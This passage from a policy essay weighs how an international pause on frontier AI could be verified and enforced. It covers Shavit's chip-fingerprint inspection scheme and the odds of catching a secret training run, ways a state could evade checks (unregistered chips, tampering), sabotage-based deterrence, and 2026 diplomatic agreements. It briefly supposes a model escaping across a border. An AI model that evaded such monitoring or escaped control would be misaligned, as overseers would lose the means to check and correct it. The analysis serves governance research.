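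The bottleneck is also getting weaker. China's largest chip manufacturer, SMIC, makes Huawei's AI processors with older printing machines. These processors lag behind Nvidia's, but a determined government can make up for some of the gap by using more of them. Ryan Hass, in the Brookings collection, argues that American export controls have sped up China's drive for self-sufficiency instead of slowing its progress. If he is right, Washington has been weakening the best tool for enforcing a future agreement by using it to compete now. Millions of advanced chips are already in use, so a register that covered only new ones would take years to become complete.

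### Checking a training run

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit published one of the most detailed proposals for checking compliance, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model). He wanted to let inspectors verify how a company had used its chips without reading its secrets. The scheme would work roughly as follows:

1. Chip makers record every advanced chip and its buyer, and inspectors later check that the owners still have them.
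2. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model in its memory. The fingerprint is a short code that would come out differently if the model were different, and nobody can work backwards from it to the model.
3. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including its data, its settings and copies of the model at intervals.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, read the saved fingerprints and ask the developer which declared run produced each one.
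5. They repeat a short stretch of that run on a computer they trust, to confirm that the record is genuine and the run was within the limit.

Random checks work well because a frontier run needs many chips at once. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1%, for a forbidden run. If those chips carry the run's fingerprints, inspectors who examine 300 chips at random will find at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the run uses 100,000 chips, examining 29 gives about the same probability. A few dozen inspectors could carry out these checks.

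The calculation fails for unregistered chips, because they can't appear in the sample however many chips the inspectors examine. Inspectors would have to find a secret cluster of smuggled or domestically made chips by other means, such as satellite images, electricity records and informants. The case of biological weapons suggests that informants may matter most, since a defector revealed how large the Soviet programme was. Building and running a cluster of 100,000 chips takes many people, and any of them might talk, though a Chinese or American engineer who did so would be taking a serious risk.

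Both sides would also have to trust the software in step 2. China would not trust fingerprints from American chips running American software, and the United States would not trust fingerprints from Huawei's. Each side would have to let the other's engineers examine its chips closely, which export controls and secrecy rules exist to prevent. Most chips now in use also lack the necessary software, and a state that owns a chip has plenty of time to tamper with it.

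The hardest part may be deciding what to forbid. Shavit designed his scheme when developers improved models mainly through one large training run. Since then, reinforcement learning on existing models has become an important source of progress, and much of its computation looks like ordinary use of a model. A fixed limit on computing power would also allow more capable models over time. Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 17,000 after one year and fewer than 500 after three. A halt would slow this improvement because researchers would have less computing power for experiments, but negotiators would still have to lower the limit regularly, and the agreement could fail each time.

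Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and that estimates of what models can do are imprecise and often wrong. But they suggest that advanced AI might help monitor arms control agreements and make promises binding. An AI inspector that read a company's records and reported only whether the company had broken a rule would answer the 2001 American objection about commercial secrets, if both sides trusted the inspector.

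A scheme like Shavit's could probably detect a large breach on known chips, but would probably miss a patient state working on a smaller scale with its own hardware. Such a scheme would be good enough if progress comes mostly from enormous projects, but not if AI models can soon improve themselves with modest computing power, because a small breach could then put the cheat far ahead.

### Deterrence by sabotage

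An agreement also needs a penalty for cheating. The mildest is that the other side resumes development, which does little good if the cheat already has a long lead. Governments could cut off chips or trade, but a state that expected to win a decisive strategic advantage might think any sanction worth enduring. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a harsher penalty and argue that it would work even without an agreement.

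Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a deterrent they call mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the idea that two nuclear powers will not attack each other because both would be ruined. If one state bids for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with spying, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil a training run, then attack power stations or cooling systems, and as a last resort bomb data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states already have these abilities and will use them if frightened enough. They therefore want governments to make the threat more stable by explaining in advance what would provoke an attack, keeping data centres away from cities, and allowing inspections that reveal as little as possible.

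The threat of sabotage lowers the value to a country of racing while its rival holds back. This can make restraint worthwhile in a contest where each side would otherwise always do better by racing. It also requires no trust, since a government that expects sabotage has less to gain from cheating, whatever it thinks of its rival. *Against racing to AGI* is otherwise hostile to racing and its supporters, but it accepts that "carefully crafted deterrence measures" might be part of the alternative.

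The danger is escalation. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an unmistakable attack, whereas under this scheme a government would strike first, when it judges that a rival's project is close to success. Governments are likely to misjudge this, for the same reasons that AI is hard to count. They may wait for certainty and act too late, or act early and start a war over a harmless model. *Against racing to AGI* notes that a belief in decisive advantage gives states a reason for preventive war, especially if the leader cannot credibly promise not to dominate the others. Rendall and colleagues warn that after a covert cyberattack, the victim may enter a crisis without knowing that its systems no longer work, and both sides may think they would win.

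Sabotage also tends to delay programmes without ending them. The Stuxnet computer virus destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them within months. A company can keep copies of its model in several places, and bombing a data centre does not remove what its engineers know. Great powers have been reluctant to attack each other in this way. In 1963 and 1964, when China was far weaker than it is now, American officials considered striking its nuclear sites but did not, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

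Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could fairly answer that frightened states will sabotage one another with or without a written doctrine, so it is better to agree on rules in advance. But a government can only keep to such rules if it can tell what its rival is building, so the threat of sabotage depends on the same monitoring that an agreement to stop would need. The threat seems more useful as a last resort behind a treaty, which would at least define a breach, than as a replacement for one.

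In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman use similar reasoning to argue that a race defeats its own purpose. They start from its supporters' assumptions that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments act rationally to survive. A Chinese government that believed this and saw the Americans getting close would expect to lose its independence and have a strong reason to attack before the project finished. A race meant to protect the United States from China would therefore make war with China more likely. Even if the winner avoided war and kept control of the superintelligence, a few officials or executives would hold more power than any democracy could check, though the race was meant to defend democracy.

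This is a strong argument against people who want to race because they think winning would be decisive, since it uses only their own premises. It is much weaker against a government that simply wants its companies to sell more AI. Katzke and Futerman also conclude that cooperation is achievable, but their premises better support the claim that it is preferable. Two governments can both want a halt and still fail to agree on one because neither has found a way to check the other.

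### What governments agreed in 2026

In 2026 governments talked about AI more than ever before, and mostly promised to keep talking.

| Event | Who took part | What it commits them to |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's visit to China, May | United States, China | Holding talks between the two governments on AI |
| Xi's visit to Washington, 23–25 September | United States, China | Exchanging views on risks and benefits; setting up a channel for AI incidents |
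| Paris Call, 9 November | Nine governments and nine companies, on the Dutch government's list | Working on common evaluations and alerts; keeping the means to shut down models under the developers' control |
| Shenzhen meeting, 19 November | United States, China | Nothing specific on AI in China's published account |
| Guterres's request in Barbados, 23 November | UN member states, as recipients | Nothing unless they choose to act on it |

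The May agreement, which a foreign ministry spokesman announced according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), led to a more definite one in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. The two sides would hold an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The American text is nearly the same but calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. An incident channel would be useful if a model escaped or an AI-run cyberattack crossed a border, because each government could quickly tell the other that it had not intended the incident. Neither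 text requires anyone to use the channel or limits what anyone may build.

Reports of the Shenzhen meeting differ on how much it added. Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, gives the official Chinese account, in which Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and Trump for more cooperation in farm products, energy and super intelligence. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement to set up such guardrails but does not specify them. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the day after the meeting that the two leaders had also agreed humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. The Chinese account does not include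 this. If both governments confirmed it, it would be a considerable step, extending the 2024 nuclear pledge to other weapons, but it would govern how armies use AI, not how fast companies develop it. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips among the strains on the friendlier relationship.

The Paris Call, which President Macron of France hosted, is the most detailed. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text and lists the signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, with companies including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), from the day after the meeting, counts six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent joined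 the discussion.

Developers who signed the declaration promise to disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of, and to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise to build in ways of shutting down models "within their control", even during training. A halt would need such a mechanism, but the declaration sets no level of danger at which a company must use it. The mechanism also could not apply to published weights, which are outside the developer's control. The signatories acknowledge the risk that people will remove the safeguards from these models, and want to address it while keeping the benefits of open development. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, which might be the most useful clause for anyone trying to detect a secret project. The declaration has no deadlines or penalties.

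António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked for something closer to a treaty. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November he urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). These are some of the things a halt would need, although he did not ask for one.

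The UN Secretary-General can request a framework but cannot impose one, and allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes that Guterres leaves office at the end of December. Even a finished treaty would bind only the states that ratified it, and many of the others want more AI. The Barbados summit's call to action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in building AI capacity in poorer countries, and participants proposed shared regional pools of chips.
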